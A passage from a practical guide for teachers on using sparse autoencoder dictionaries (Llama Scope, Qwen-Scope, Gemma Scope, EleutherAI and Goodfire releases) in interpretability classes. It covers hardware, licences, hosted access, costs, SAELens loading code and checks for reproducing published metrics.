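Despite its name, Llama Scope 2 is for Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, and its purpose is circuit tracing. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page dates it to April 2026. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, the standard Circuit Tracer replaces the MLP blocks with cross-layer transcoders but keeps the model's own attention, with its patterns held fixed. The resulting graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to the source token.

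OpenMOSS fills this gap with *Lorsa* (low-rank sparse attention), which breaks an attention layer into many small units, few of them active at once. Together with transcoders for the MLP blocks, these units form what the group calls a complete replacement model. In the graphs on Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, circles are transcoder latents and triangles are Lorsa units. Clicking a triangle shows which pairs of latents, one from each position, contributed most to the attention between the two positions. The page *13-LLAMASCOPE-2-LORSA-16K-K64* shows one layer's settings, an expansion factor of 8 (about 16,000 units) and $k = 64$. The original Llama Scope is the better choice for students who want to browse concepts in a residual stream.

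### EleutherAI and Goodfire

Two other groups have released dictionaries for Llama models. They cover very few layers, but each offers something that Llama Scope lacks.

| Release | Model | Layers and sites | Width | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B, base | All 32 layers, four positions | 32K, 128K | About 50 |
| EleutherAI, 32x | Llama 3.1 8B, base | MLP at 23 and 29 | 131K | Set by TopK |
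| EleutherAI, 64x | Llama 3.1 8B, base | Residual stream and MLP at 23 and 29 | 262K | Adjustable |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | Layer 19 | Not stated | 91 |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.3 70B, instruction-tuned | Residual stream at 50 | At least 65,499 | 121 |

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained its dictionaries on about 8.5 billion tokens of web text. The wider set, *sae-llama-3.1-8b-64x*, uses a loss called MultiTopK, which trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at more than one value of $k$. Students can change $k$ on the same dictionary and watch how the reconstruction and the list of active latents change. In Gemma Scope, each sparsity level is a separately trained dictionary with different latents. The drawback is that the available layers, 23 and 29, are both late in the network. An older EleutherAI set for Llama 3 8B, *sae-llama-3-8b-32x-v2*, seems to offer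 more layers, but according to its card, only layer 24 is fully trained and the others are early checkpoints.

*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (January 2025) describes SAEs that Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained directly on the instruction-tuned models, using conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. They are the natural choice for studying a Llama chat model if one layer is enough. A class could also compare the 8B SAE with Llama Scope's L19R-8x to look for chat-specific latents, though the two differ in many ways besides the model version.

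Goodfire deliberately released incomplete dictionaries. *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-SAE-l19*, the card for the 8B model, states that the company removed toxic features before release. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* reports that the removals, including dead latents, came to about 30% of the latents for the 8B model and 3.5% for the 70B model. If students search the 8B dictionary for violence or crime and find nothing, they can't conclude that Llama lacks those features.

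Goodfire also published a steering test on the 70B model. The company asked the model about the Andromeda galaxy while it amplified a latent for pirate speech, and another language model scored the answers for coherence and for how pirate-like they were. Most facts were still right at a steering strength of 0.6, many were wrong at 1.0, and all were wrong at 1.4. The score stayed high even at 1.4 because Goodfire had not asked the scoring model to check facts. In Goodfire's experience, narrower and sparser dictionaries steer better, while wider ones are likely to be better for classifying text.

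### Qwen-Scope

The broadest recent release is *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), which provides a residual-stream dictionary for every layer of seven models in Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series. It has no attention dictionaries, MLP dictionaries or transcoders.

| Model | Version | Layers | Width and L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Base | 28 | 32K at L0 50 and 100 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Base | 24 | 32K at L0 50 and 100 |
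| Qwen3-8B | Base | 36 | 64K at L0 50 and 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Base | 32 | 64K at L0 50 and 100 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Instruction-tuned | 64 | 80K at L0 50 and 100 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Base | 48 | 32K at L0 50, 128K at L0 100 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Base | 40 | 32K at L0 50, 128K at L0 100 |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a small part of the network. Their two dictionaries per layer differ in both width and L0, so students comparing them can't separate the effect of width from that of L0. With the other five models, students can study the effect of L0 at a fixed width in any layer.

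Unlike Llama Scope, the Qwen dictionaries use TopK without a conversion, so a student should find 50 or 100 active latents on each token. The Qwen Team excluded activations with extreme norms from training. In Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, these mostly occur on the first token of a text, so students should skip that token. The paper numbers layers from 1, but SAELens numbers them from 0, as the list in Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b* shows, so the paper's layer 20 is `layer19` in code.

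The Qwen Team says that almost all of the dictionaries have a negligible number of dead latents. In its account of the training, the team reports no explained variance or delta loss and concentrates on applications. In one application, it built a toxicity detector with no further training. For each latent in a layer, the team computed the share of toxic texts on which the latent fired at least once and subtracted the same share for clean texts. It kept up to ten latents with the largest differences and labelled a new text toxic if any of them fired on any token.

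On English texts, the best layer in each of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B detected toxicity with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) above 0.90. Half the test texts were toxic, so a detector that labels everything toxic would score 0.67. The team chose the best layer using the test results, which inflates the scores slightly. Latents selected on English also worked in many of the other twelve languages, more reliably in Qwen3-8B.

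The main gap is in chat models, since only the 27B dictionaries come from an instruction-tuned model. Neuronpedia lists several independent sets for Qwen models, including one by David Chanin for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B. For Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen-Scope covers concepts and Llama Scope 2 covers circuits, but the two suites probably describe different weights. Qwen-Scope uses the base model, while Alibaba gives the plain name "Qwen3-1.7B" to the version with further training. A teacher who wants to combine the suites should check which model each one loads.

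## Hardware, licences and hosted access

A model usually takes up far more memory than its dictionary, so the hardware a class needs depends mostly on the model. However, some very wide dictionaries are larger than the model itself.

### The size of a dictionary

The encoder has one weight for each combination of a latent and an entry of the activation, and the decoder has the same number. For an activation with $n$ entries and a dictionary of width $M$,

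$$\text{parameters} = 2nM + M + n \approx 2nM.$$

The two small terms are the biases, and JumpReLU adds another $M$ parameters for the thresholds. Each parameter takes 4 bytes in 32-bit precision and 2 bytes in 16-bit.

Neuronpedia's *gpt2-small · 0-res-jb* lists Bloom's layer 0 dictionary as having 24,576 latents in 32-bit precision. The residual stream has 768 entries, so the dictionary has 38 million parameters, which take up 0.15 GB.

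The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 entries, according to Hugging Face's *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b*, a set of analysis files for the model. A 16K dictionary therefore has 75 million parameters and takes up 0.3 GB. The widest dictionary, Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-1m*, has 1,048,576 latents. It therefore has 4.8 billion parameters, compared with 2.6 billion in the model itself, and takes up 19.3 GB.

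Each Llama Scope dictionary has 0.27 billion parameters at 32K and 1.07 billion at 128K. Neuronpedia lists the data type of *llama3.1-8b · 4-llamascope-res-32k* as bfloat16, so the files should take about 0.54 GB and 2.1 GB respectively. He et al. advise against the 128K attention dictionaries because so many of their latents are inactive.

For Gemma's attention dictionaries, $n$ is the combined size of the attention heads' outputs, which can differ from the size of the residual stream. In the Hugging Face discussion *head_dim in config*, a user asks why each of Gemma 3 270M's four heads has 256 entries rather than a quarter of the residual stream's 640. Together the heads produce 1,024 entries, so an attention dictionary for this model is 1.6 times as large as a residual-stream dictionary of the same width.

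The formula agrees well with real downloads. Hugging Face's *Llama 3.2 1B SAEs (layers 0–15)* describes a package of 16 dictionaries with $n = 2{,}048$ and $M = 32{,}768$. In 32-bit precision they should take 8.0 GiB, and the package is about 8.1 GiB. (A GiB is 7% larger than a GB, which explains some apparent mismatches between a calculation and a file listing.)

### Adding the model

Each total in the table is the model's weights plus those of one residual-stream dictionary. "Laptop" means a laptop with 16 GB of memory, and "free GPU" means the 16 GB card that free notebook services have usually offered.

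| Model | Width | Dictionary parameters | Total, 32-bit | Total, 16-bit | Smallest practical hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 25K | 38 million | 0.6 GB | 0.3 GB | Laptop |
| Gemma 3 270M | 16K | 21 million | 1.2 GB | 0.6 GB | Laptop |
| Gemma 3 270M | 256K | 336 million | 2.4 GB | 1.2 GB | Laptop |
| Gemma 3 1B | 16K | 38 million | 4.2 GB | 2.1 GB | Laptop |
| Gemma 3 1B | 256K | 604 million | 6.4 GB | 3.2 GB | Laptop |
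| Gemma 2 2B | 16K | 75 million | 10.8 GB | 5.4 GB | Free GPU |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1M | 4.8 billion | 29.8 GB | 14.9 GB | 24 GB card, 16-bit |
| Gemma 3 4B | 64K | 336 million | 18.5 GB | 9.3 GB | 24 GB card |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32K | 268 million | 33.2 GB | 16.6 GB | 24 GB card, 16-bit |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128K | 1.07 billion | 36.4 GB | 18.2 GB | 24 GB card, 16-bit |
| Gemma 2 9B | 131K | 940 million | 40.7 GB | 20.4 GB | 24 GB card, 16-bit, short prompts |
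| Gemma 2 27B | 131K | 1.2 billion | 113.7 GB | 56.9 GB | 80 GB card, 16-bit |

The precision of the files is worth checking before a class downloads them, because it affects the download size. Google distributes Gemma 2 2B in 32-bit precision (*gemma-2-2b*), so each student downloads about 10.5 GB even if the code then loads the model in 16-bit. The Gemma 3 weights are in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, according to the card for a converted copy, kerasformers' *gemma-3-270m*.

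A class can also run the model in one precision and the dictionary in another, but this works poorly for Gemma 2 2B with the 1M dictionary. The model takes 5.2 GB in 16-bit and the dictionary as released takes 19.3 GB, which together leave almost no memory free on a 24 GB card. Students therefore have to convert the dictionary to 16-bit too.

Activations take additional space, though little unless they are stored. A million tokens from one layer of Gemma 2 2B fill 9.2 GB at 32-bit precision. The latents can take much more, because most code returns every latent's value for every token, including the zeros. For 1,024 tokens, that is 67 MB with a 16K dictionary and 4.3 GB with the 1M dictionary. The model also outputs a score for each of roughly 256,000 vocabulary entries at every token, which takes about 1 GB for the same 1,024 tokens.

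Students who only want activations can reduce computation by stopping the model after the layer they need. In TransformerLens, `stop_at_layer=13` runs layers 0 to 12 and skips the rest.

### What a laptop can do

On a laptop without a GPU, speed matters as well as memory. A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token. If a laptop manages 200 billion operations per second, Gemma 2 2B can process a 100-token prompt in under three seconds, which is fine for trying sentences. A million tokens, enough to collect examples for most common latents, would take about 7 hours with Gemma 2 2B and about 20 minutes with GPT-2 small.

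Gemma 3 270M and GPT-2 small run at similar speed if students stop each model at a middle layer, because their transformer blocks are similar in size. Google's *Introducing Gemma 3 270M* attributes about 170 million of the Gemma model's parameters to the embeddings, which store one vector for each vocabulary entry, and 100 million to the transformer blocks. GPT-2 small has about 85 million parameters in its blocks.

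A class that chooses the smaller model mostly gives up factual knowledge and the ability to follow instructions. On the trivia test TriviaQA, the base versions of Gemma 3 270M and Gemma 3 1B score 15.4 and 39.8, according to Google's *gemma-3-270m*, and Google gives 59.4 for Gemma 2 2B. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, the instruction-tuned 270M model scores 51.2 and the 1B model 80.2. An exercise on how a model recalls facts would often fail on the 270M model because it hasn't learned the fact. The difference matters much less for a first look at latents for punctuation, languages or topics.

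A small machine can also use part of a very wide dictionary. Because JumpReLU latents don't depend on one another, a teacher can load the 1M dictionary once on a large machine, pick 50 latents and save only their parameters. These take less than 1 MB, including the decoder columns, instead of 19.3 GB for the full dictionary. Students can measure and steer the 50 latents on any computer that runs the model, but they can't compute the reconstruction or delta loss. This doesn't work for dictionaries that still use TopK, such as those in Qwen-Scope.

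### Free notebooks and bfloat16

For years, Google Colab has given users of its free notebooks an Nvidia T4 GPU when one was available. Hugging Face's *llama-3.1-8b-base* page still links to a notebook that fine-tunes Llama 3.1 8B on a T4. Google doesn't promise free users a particular GPU, or any GPU at a given hour, so a teacher should run `nvidia-smi` on a free account a few days before class to see which GPU, if any, it gets.

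The T4 has 16 GB of memory but no hardware support for bfloat16, which Nvidia added in its next generation of data-centre cards. PyTorch can emulate the format on a T4, so `torch.cuda.is_bf16_supported()` can return `True` even though bfloat16 runs slowly there. Calling the function with `including_emulation=False` checks for hardware support only.

The other 16-bit format, float16, is fast on a T4 but can't hold numbers above 65,504. Activations in Gemma models can exceed that limit and turn into infinities, and the model then outputs nonsense or nothing at all. 32-bit is the safe choice for Gemma on a T4, and Gemma 2 2B and smaller models fit in memory at that precision. Gemma 3 4B is the first model in the table that doesn't fit.

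If a free notebook crashes while loading Gemma 2 2B, it has probably run out of system RAM. Free notebooks have typically had 12 to 13 GB, and TransformerLens converts a model after loading it, so two copies can briefly exist in memory. Loading the weights in bfloat16, moving them to the GPU and converting them to 32-bit there reduces peak RAM use. The conversion doesn't restore the precision lost in loading, but Lieberum and colleagues found that 16-bit precision made a negligible difference to Gemma Scope.

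### Quantised models

The notebook that fine-tunes Llama 3.1 8B on a T4 must shrink the model, since the 16-bit weights alone take 16 GB. *Quantisation* does this by storing most weights in 8 or 4 bits. Google provides code for loading models in both formats with the bitsandbytes library. Bitsandbytes does not quantise the embeddings, so Llama 3.1 8B takes about 9 GB in 8-bit and 5.6 GB in 4-bit. Either version would fit on a T4 along with a Llama Scope dictionary.

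The 16-bit result for Gemma Scope doesn't show that the dictionary still matches the model at 8 or 4 bits. Quantisation changes the weights in every layer, so the activations that reach the dictionary differ slightly from those it was trained on, and the differences can add up with depth. Latents close to their threshold may switch on or off as a result, while strong activations should mostly survive. I expect dashboards to look right in 8-bit but delta loss and weak latents to become unreliable, though this is a guess until someone measures it.

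A teacher can measure the effect of quantisation cheaply on a rented 24 GB card by running a few thousand tokens through the 16-bit and quantised models and comparing L0, explained variance and the ten strongest latents on each token. Quantisation itself raises the model's loss, so the baseline for delta loss has to be the quantised model without the dictionary.

### Model licences and approval

Anyone can download GPT-2 small and Alibaba's Qwen3 models without an account or approval. The Qwen3 models have the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. To download Gemma or Llama, users need a Hugging Face account and must accept the developer's terms.

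Google processes access requests for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 immediately. Each student then needs an access token, which works like a password for the download. The token belongs in the notebook's secrets panel rather than in a cell that someone might share.

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, last modified on 1 April 2026, require users to have the legal capacity to enter the agreement, "including being of sufficient age of consent". They specify no minimum age and list no excluded countries. The capacity requirement will rarely be a problem for university students but might be for a school class. A teacher can accept the terms for a school only if they have the authority to bind it. The terms also incorporate a separate policy on prohibited uses, which is worth reading before an exercise that steers a model towards harmful text.

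A teacher may want to put one copy of Gemma on a shared drive, since thirty separate downloads of the 2B model come to over 300 GB. Google permits this on conditions:

- The students get a copy of the terms.
- The use restrictions are an enforceable part of whatever agreement covers the students' access, and the teacher tells them so.
- Any files the teacher has changed carry a notice of the change.
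- A text file named "Notice" accompanies the weights, with a sentence that Google prescribes.

Running Gemma on a server that students reach through a web page also counts as distribution, though the last condition doesn't apply in that case. Unofficial copies are subject to the same terms, which cover the weights "regardless of the source that you obtained it from". The terms don't cover Gemma 4, which has its own licence.

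Meta's procedure for Llama is slower. Applicants fill in a form with their name, date of birth, country and affiliation, then wait minutes or days for Meta to approve or refuse the request. Students should apply at least two weeks ahead, and the class needs a fallback for anyone still waiting. Re-uploaded copies of Llama are easy to find, but Meta's licence still applies to them. Some uploaders have also fine-tuned or quantised the model, so the dictionary fits it less well.

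### Dictionary licences

The dictionaries are much easier to get. Google licenses its Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 repositories under CC-BY-4.0, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the files if they credit the source. A teacher can hand out the 50 selected latents from the earlier example with a line of attribution.

Llama Scope's front page lists its licence as Apache 2.0, but the licensing of the repositories that hold the weights is less clear. In early 2025, Fudan NLP's *Llama3_1-8B-Base-LXR-8x* had no licence label. The front page is good evidence of what He and colleagues intended, but a university that is strict about licences may want to ask them to confirm.

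A dictionary's licence does not cover the language model it was trained on. Without the model, students can still compare decoder columns, for example to find latents with similar directions. Any exercise that uses text requires the model's activations, so students need either the model's weights or a service that runs the model.

### Neuronpedia

Students need only a browser to use Neuronpedia. They can search the explanations of latents, or enter a sentence and see which latents it activates. Neuronpedia's *Llama3.1-8B* offers search by sentence for Llama Scope and EleutherAI's dictionaries, so students can examine an 8B model without a GPU or Meta's approval. The Gemma Scope 2 demo covers the instruction-tuned 27B model, which would need an 80 GB card to run locally.

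Neuronpedia's page for a single latent has a field for testing new text, a steering tool and a list of the latents with the most similar directions. Users can also generate a new explanation with a language model and embed the page in a course website. The embedding code has separate switches for the explanation, plots, examples and test field, so a teacher can hide the explanation and let students write their own first.

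Live requests are the part of hosted access most likely to cause problems in class, and they put much more load on the service than browsing saved examples. The GPT-2 small page lists no limit on them, but a free service has to ration its GPUs somehow, and thirty students on one campus network may look like a single heavy user. If each student tries ten steering settings in 15 minutes, the class sends 300 requests, or 20 a minute. It would be sensible to ask Neuronpedia's maintainers about limits beforehand and to have students work in pairs.

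Neuronpedia also has an API for the same functions, and an exports page for downloading explanations and activations in bulk. For a graded assignment, the exports are safer than the API because the site may be busy just before the deadline. Not every dictionary has live inference, so the teacher should test the exact model and dictionary before planning a session around them.

### Remote execution with nnsight and NDIF

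Neuronpedia limits students to the operations its pages and API provide. For anything else on a large model, they can write their own code and run it on GPUs provided by the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service that hosts open models and is led from Northeastern University. Using the Python library nnsight, students mark the activations they want to read or change inside a block that starts with `model.trace(prompt, remote=True)`. The library sends these instructions to NDIF, which runs the model and returns whatever the student asked to save.

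The dictionary can run on the student's laptop while the model runs on the server. For a 20-token prompt, one layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces 20 vectors of 4,096 numbers, about 160 KB in 16-bit. NDIF returns these, and the laptop applies the 32K dictionary, which takes 0.54 GB. To steer the model, the student sends the server one decoder column of 4,096 numbers.

Measuring delta loss takes two requests. The first fetches the activations, which the laptop uses to compute the reconstruction. The second replaces the original activations with the reconstruction and returns the loss. This is exact for a single layer, because changing a layer's output has no effect on the layers before it. Using dictionaries in two layers takes another request, because the later dictionary needs activations that already reflect the earlier replacement. Generating text with the reconstruction in place would take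 a new request for every token, which is too slow for class.

Users need a free NDIF key. nnsight loads the tokenizer and configuration from Hugging Face, so users usually also need access to the model there, which for Llama still requires approval. NDIF changes which models it hosts and queues requests, so a teacher should check the current list and ask about capacity before thirty people run code at the same time.

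### Costs for thirty students

Suppose a class has three two-hour sessions, and each machine runs an extra half hour per session for setup and overruns. That makes 7.5 hours per machine. Rental prices differ between providers and change often, so the table shows three hourly rates. The lowest matches Bloom's 2024 estimate for an A6000, which has 48 GB of memory.

| Arrangement | GPU hours | At $0.50 | At $1.00 | At $2.50 |
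|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops with GPT-2 small or Gemma 3 270M, or Neuronpedia | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Three shared 80 GB cards, Gemma 2 2B | 22.5 | $11 | $23 | $56 |
| One 24 GB card per pair of students | 112.5 | $56 | $113 | $281 |
| One 24 GB card per student | 225 | $113 | $225 | $563 |

An 80 GB card will rarely be available at the lowest rate, so the last column is the realistic one for the shared cards. Each card would serve ten students. A copy of Gemma 2 2B with a 16K dictionary takes 5.4 GB in 16-bit, or about 6.5 GB per student with working memory. Sharing cards is the cheapest way to give everyone a 2B model, but somebody has to set up the accounts, and one student who loads the 1M dictionary can crash the session for the other nine.

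One 24 GB card per pair of students is easier to run and is enough for every model in the memory table except Gemma 2 27B. Five hours of homework per student adds 150 GPU hours, or $150 at $1.00 an hour.

Storage can cost as much as the GPUs. If thirty machines each keep a 50 GB disk between sessions, at an assumed $0.10 per GB per month, the disks cost $150 a month. Deleting the disks after each session and downloading the files again is usually cheaper. At 100 MB per second, Gemma 2 2B and a 16K dictionary download in under two minutes.

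Leaving the machines running between sessions is an expensive mistake. If sessions are a week apart, thirty machines left on from the first session to the third would use about 10,000 GPU hours, or about $10,000 at $1.00 an hour. Most providers offer an automatic shutdown or a spending limit, and the teacher should set one before giving students access.

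## Selecting a dictionary and testing it before class

A class using Gemma 2 2B still has hundreds of dictionaries to choose from. It is easiest to choose the layer first, then the width, then the sparsity level. The layer determines what information the activation contains, whereas width and sparsity only affect how the dictionary divides it up.

### Layer, width and sparsity

An early layer suits exercises on spelling, word fragments and fixed phrases. Reconstructions usually do less damage there, and steering a latent can still affect most of the network. A later layer is better for exercises on the topic or tone of a paragraph, because the attention blocks must first combine information from many words. Later latents also affect the output more directly, so students can learn more from the tokens these latents promote. The last layer is a poor choice, at least for GPT-2 small and Llama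 3.1 8B, whose last-layer dictionaries performed badly.

The middle of the network is a reasonable default, but a short test is better. The teacher writes ten pairs of sentences that differ only in the property the class will study, and runs them through dictionaries at three or four depths. The best layer is the one where a single latent fires on the sentence with the property in every pair and not on the other. With only five pairs, a latent that fires at random on half of all sentences would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing this test, so in a dictionary of 24,576 such latents, about 24 would pass by luck. With ten pairs, the expected number is 0.02. The sentences may also share some property the teacher didn't intend, so it's worth trying the chosen latent on new ones.

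A narrow dictionary has broader latents that each fire on more text, so students find examples sooner. A wide dictionary reconstructs better and may have a separate latent for a rare concept that a narrow one lumps together with others. But it may split a common concept across several latents, so a student who steers one of them changes only part of the concept. It makes sense to start with the narrowest dictionary available and go wider only if none of its latents isolates the concept. For Gemma Scope 2, that means trying 16K before the 64K or 256K that Google recommends.

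Only some suites offer a choice of sparsity. A lower L0 gives students fewer latents to read on each token, with fewer weak ones among them, and removing one tends to have a larger effect. However, the reconstruction is worse than with a higher L0.

Choosing an SAE with too low an L0 is probably worse than choosing one with too high an L0. On synthetic data with known features, an SAE with too high an L0 still learns many correct latents, while too low an L0 distorts all of them. Reconstruction error doesn't reveal this distortion. At an L0 of 5, an SAE with the correct directions had a squared error of 4.88, while one that had learned wrong directions had an error of 2.73. Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real model. An L0 of 10 to 20 is fine for a first look at dashboards, but 30 to 100 seems safer for an exercise that depends on what one latent means.

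For Gemma Scope, Google provides the identifier `canonical`, which selects the dictionary whose average L0 is closest to 100. Sparsity still varies between layers. At layer 2 of the 2B model, for example, the nearest L0 values at width 16K are 53 and 141, so the canonical dictionary is the one with 141. A class that compares layers should choose dictionaries by their actual L0 instead.

### Loading with SAELens

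SAELens loads a dictionary by two names: `release` for the set and `sae_id` for the dictionary within it. This code loads GPT-2 small and Bloom's layer 8 dictionary:

```python
from sae_lens import SAE, HookedSAETransformer

model = HookedSAETransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2-small", device="cpu")
sae = SAE.from_pretrained(
    release="gpt2-small-res-jb",
    sae_id="blocks.8.hook_resid_pre",
    device="cpu",
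)
print(sae.cfg.metadata.hook_name, sae.cfg.metadata.context_size)
```

The last line prints where in the model the activations should come from and the passage length used in training, if the release records them.

Older tutorials often assign three results, as in `sae, cfg_dict, sparsity = SAE.from_pretrained(...)`. This matches SAELens's earlier documentation, but the current examples assign only the dictionary, `sae`, so an error or warning about unpacking comes from the library version and doesn't mean the download failed. Decode Research explains that the original training settings are still available through `SAE.from_pretrained_with_cfg_and_sparsity()`.

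Names are less consistent for Gemma Scope 2. For the instruction-tuned 4B model, SAELens's *Usage Guide* uses the release name `gemma-scope-2-4b-it-res`, while McDougall and colleagues use `gemma-scope-2-4b-it-resid_post` on the model card. The highest L0 setting is "large" on the card but "big" in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. Copying both names from SAELens's list of pretrained dictionaries is safer than assembling them by hand.

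Gemma 3 also needs a different model class, `SAETransformerBridge`, which requires version 3 of TransformerLens. SAELens gives the installation command as `pip install transformer-lens>=3.0.0b0`. In most shells, including a notebook's, the `>` redirects the output to a file, so pip never receives the version number. Quoting the requirement, as in `pip install "transformer-lens>=3.0.0b0"`, fixes this.

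### The reproduction test

Before class, the teacher should measure L0, variance explained and delta loss on a few thousand tokens and compare them with the published figures. The code below continues the example. `texts` is a list of 32 documents from OpenWebText, each longer than 128 tokens, so the test uses 4,096 tokens.

```python
import torch

skip = 1   # leave the start token out
name = sae.cfg.metadata.hook_name
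tokens = model.to_tokens(texts, prepend_bos=True)[:, :128]

def splice(act, hook):
    return torch.cat([act[:, :skip], sae(act[:, skip:])], dim=1)

with torch.no_grad():
    clean, cache = model.run_with_cache(
        tokens, return_type="loss", names_filter=name)
    spliced = model.run_with_hooks(
        tokens, return_type="loss", fwd_hooks=[(name, splice)])
    x = cache[name][:, skip:]
    f = sae.encode(x)
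    error = (x - sae.decode(f)).pow(2).sum()
    spread = (x - x.mean(dim=(0, 1))).pow(2).sum()

print("L0:", (f > 0).sum(-1).float().mean().item())
print("Variance explained:", (1 - error / spread).item())
print("Loss:", clean.item(), "with SAE:", spliced.item())
```

The limits in this table are rules of thumb, wide enough to allow for variation between text samples. A result between the two ranges is a reason to repeat the test with more documents.

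| Measure | Published for layer 8 | Acceptable | Probably a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 65.5 | 55–75 | Below 45 or above 90 |
| Variance explained | 92.6% | 85–96% | Below 80% |
| Loss without the dictionary | 3.3 | 3.1–3.5 | Below 2.8 or above 3.8 |
| Delta loss | 0.15 | 0.08–0.25 | Above 0.4 |

The model's own loss varies a lot between samples because some documents are much easier to predict than others. Delta loss varies less because both losses are measured on the same tokens. Bloom rounded the original loss to 3.3, so the published delta of 0.15 could be anything from 0.10 to 0.20.

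All three measures are necessary, because a teacher who checks only L0 can miss a large discrepancy in loss. A commenter on *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* tried to reproduce Bloom's results on passages of any length. At layer 7, his L0 was 59.2, close to the published 57.3, but his loss was 4.38 instead of 3.45. His variance explained was 86% instead of 93%, though a different formula might have accounted for that gap. At layer 1, his L0 of 15 was almost exactly right, but his loss was 6.45 instead of 3.33.

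Checking L0 won't reveal that activations come from the wrong layer with dictionaries that still use plain TopK, such as Qwen-Scope's, because they keep $k$ latents on every token regardless of the input.

Variance explained also doesn't determine delta loss. According to *sae reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, replacing an activation with an SAE's reconstruction raises the loss about 2 to 4.5 times as much as replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original.

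If delta loss is too high, the code that inserts the reconstruction may have a bug. Setting `sae.use_error_term = True` makes SAELens add the reconstruction error back, so the output equals the original activation. Delta loss should then be zero, apart from rounding error. If it isn't, something other than the dictionary is causing the problem.

Neuronpedia's page for the Gemma 2 2B layer 12 dictionary at width 16K lists losses of 2.94 and 3.05 for the same test, along with 75% variance explained and an average activation length of 149. For Gemma Scope 2, a teacher may have only the L0 in `config.json` to compare with, so the check with `use_error_term` is more important.

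### Common mistakes and their symptoms

It is easy to take activations from one layer too early or too late, because Bloom's dictionaries use activations from the start of a layer, Gemma Scope's use those from the end, and the libraries number these points differently.

| Where to read the activation | Bloom, layer 8 | Gemma Scope, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre` | `blocks.12.hook_resid_post` |
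| Hugging Face, output of a layer | Layer 7 | Layer 12 |
| Hugging Face, list of hidden states | `hidden_states[8]` | `hidden_states[13]` |

The list of hidden states begins with the embeddings, which shifts the index of every layer's output by one. Bloom ranked taking activations from the wrong place first among the possible causes of the failed reproduction.

Applying a dictionary one layer off has only mild effects, because each layer adds little to the residual stream. The latents often still look plausible, but variance explained falls and delta loss rises. To find the right layer, the teacher can compute variance explained on activations from three consecutive layers. It should be clearly highest at the correct layer.

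If thousands of latents fire on the first token of a prompt, the average L0 probably includes a start token that the developers left out of training. ShayanShamsi posted an example from Gemma 2 9B in *The L0 of the SAE does not quite match*. The dictionary was labeled with an L0 of 68, but 5,245 latents were active on the first token. The prompt's average L0 is 167 with that token and 105 without it.

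A missing start token is harder to spot. Gemma models predict poorly without one, so the loss rises even before the dictionary is in place. In TransformerLens, the `prepend_bos` argument controls whether the library adds the token. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* notes that an explicit argument overrides the default, so the test code passes one. If a chat template already includes a start token, the library's default can add a second.

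The remaining gap between 105 and 68 arose because ShayanShamsi was applying a base-model dictionary to the instruction-tuned model. Google replied that this was expected, because instruction-tuned Gemma models generally have activations with larger norms, which push more latents over their thresholds. A teacher who sees L0 rise by half on a chat model should repeat the test on the base model before looking for a bug.

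TransformerLens by default changes a model's weights when it loads them. In GPT-2 small, for example, it subtracts the mean from everything the layers write into the residual stream. The model's normalization steps would remove that mean anyway, so the predictions stay the same, but the activations change. Most dictionaries were trained on unprocessed activations, so they give poor figures on the changed ones, even though the model's loss is correct without the dictionary. SAELens therefore recommends loading the model with `from_pretrained_no_processing`.

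Bloom's dictionaries are probably an exception, because the default processing was standard when he trained them. The example therefore uses plain `from_pretrained`. The `model_from_pretrained_kwargs` entry in a dictionary's training settings may show which version is right. If it doesn't, the teacher can run the test both ways and keep whichever version comes closer to the published figures.

*Scaling.* Lieberum and colleagues trained on activations rescaled to a mean squared length of 1, then adjusted the finished weights to accept raw activations. If a student's code normalizes the input again, the vectors will be about 149 times too short for the layer 12 dictionary, and L0 will probably fall close to zero. Printing the average length of the input vectors is the quickest check. In SAELens, the `normalize_activations` setting records any scaling that the library applies.

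The first encoding example in SAELens's guide can also mislead. It feeds the dictionary random numbers to show the shapes of the inputs and outputs, so the average L0 it prints has nothing to do with language and shouldn't be expected to match any other L0 figure.

If L0 is normal but the loss is very high, as in the failed reproduction, the passages are probably longer than those used in training. A plot of reconstruction error by position confirms this if the error starts to climb near the training length, which is 128 tokens for Bloom's dictionaries.

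*Padding* can have the opposite effect. If some documents are shorter than the passage length, the tokenizer adds padding tokens, which are easy to predict once there are several in a row, so the loss is misleadingly low. The commenter suspected this in Bloom's figures before Logan Riggs found the real cause.

### Why figures from different suites don't compare

The reproduction test compares a dictionary with its own published results. These results are not a sound basis for ranking the suites, because the suites' developers measured different things.

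| | Bloom, GPT-2 small | Gemma Scope | Llama Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | OpenWebText | Gemma 1's pretraining distribution | SlimPajama |
| Longest passage | 128 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Evaluation tokens | Not stated | About 2.1 million | 50 million |
| Squared error divided by | Variance, see below | Error of predicting the mean | Squared length of the activation |

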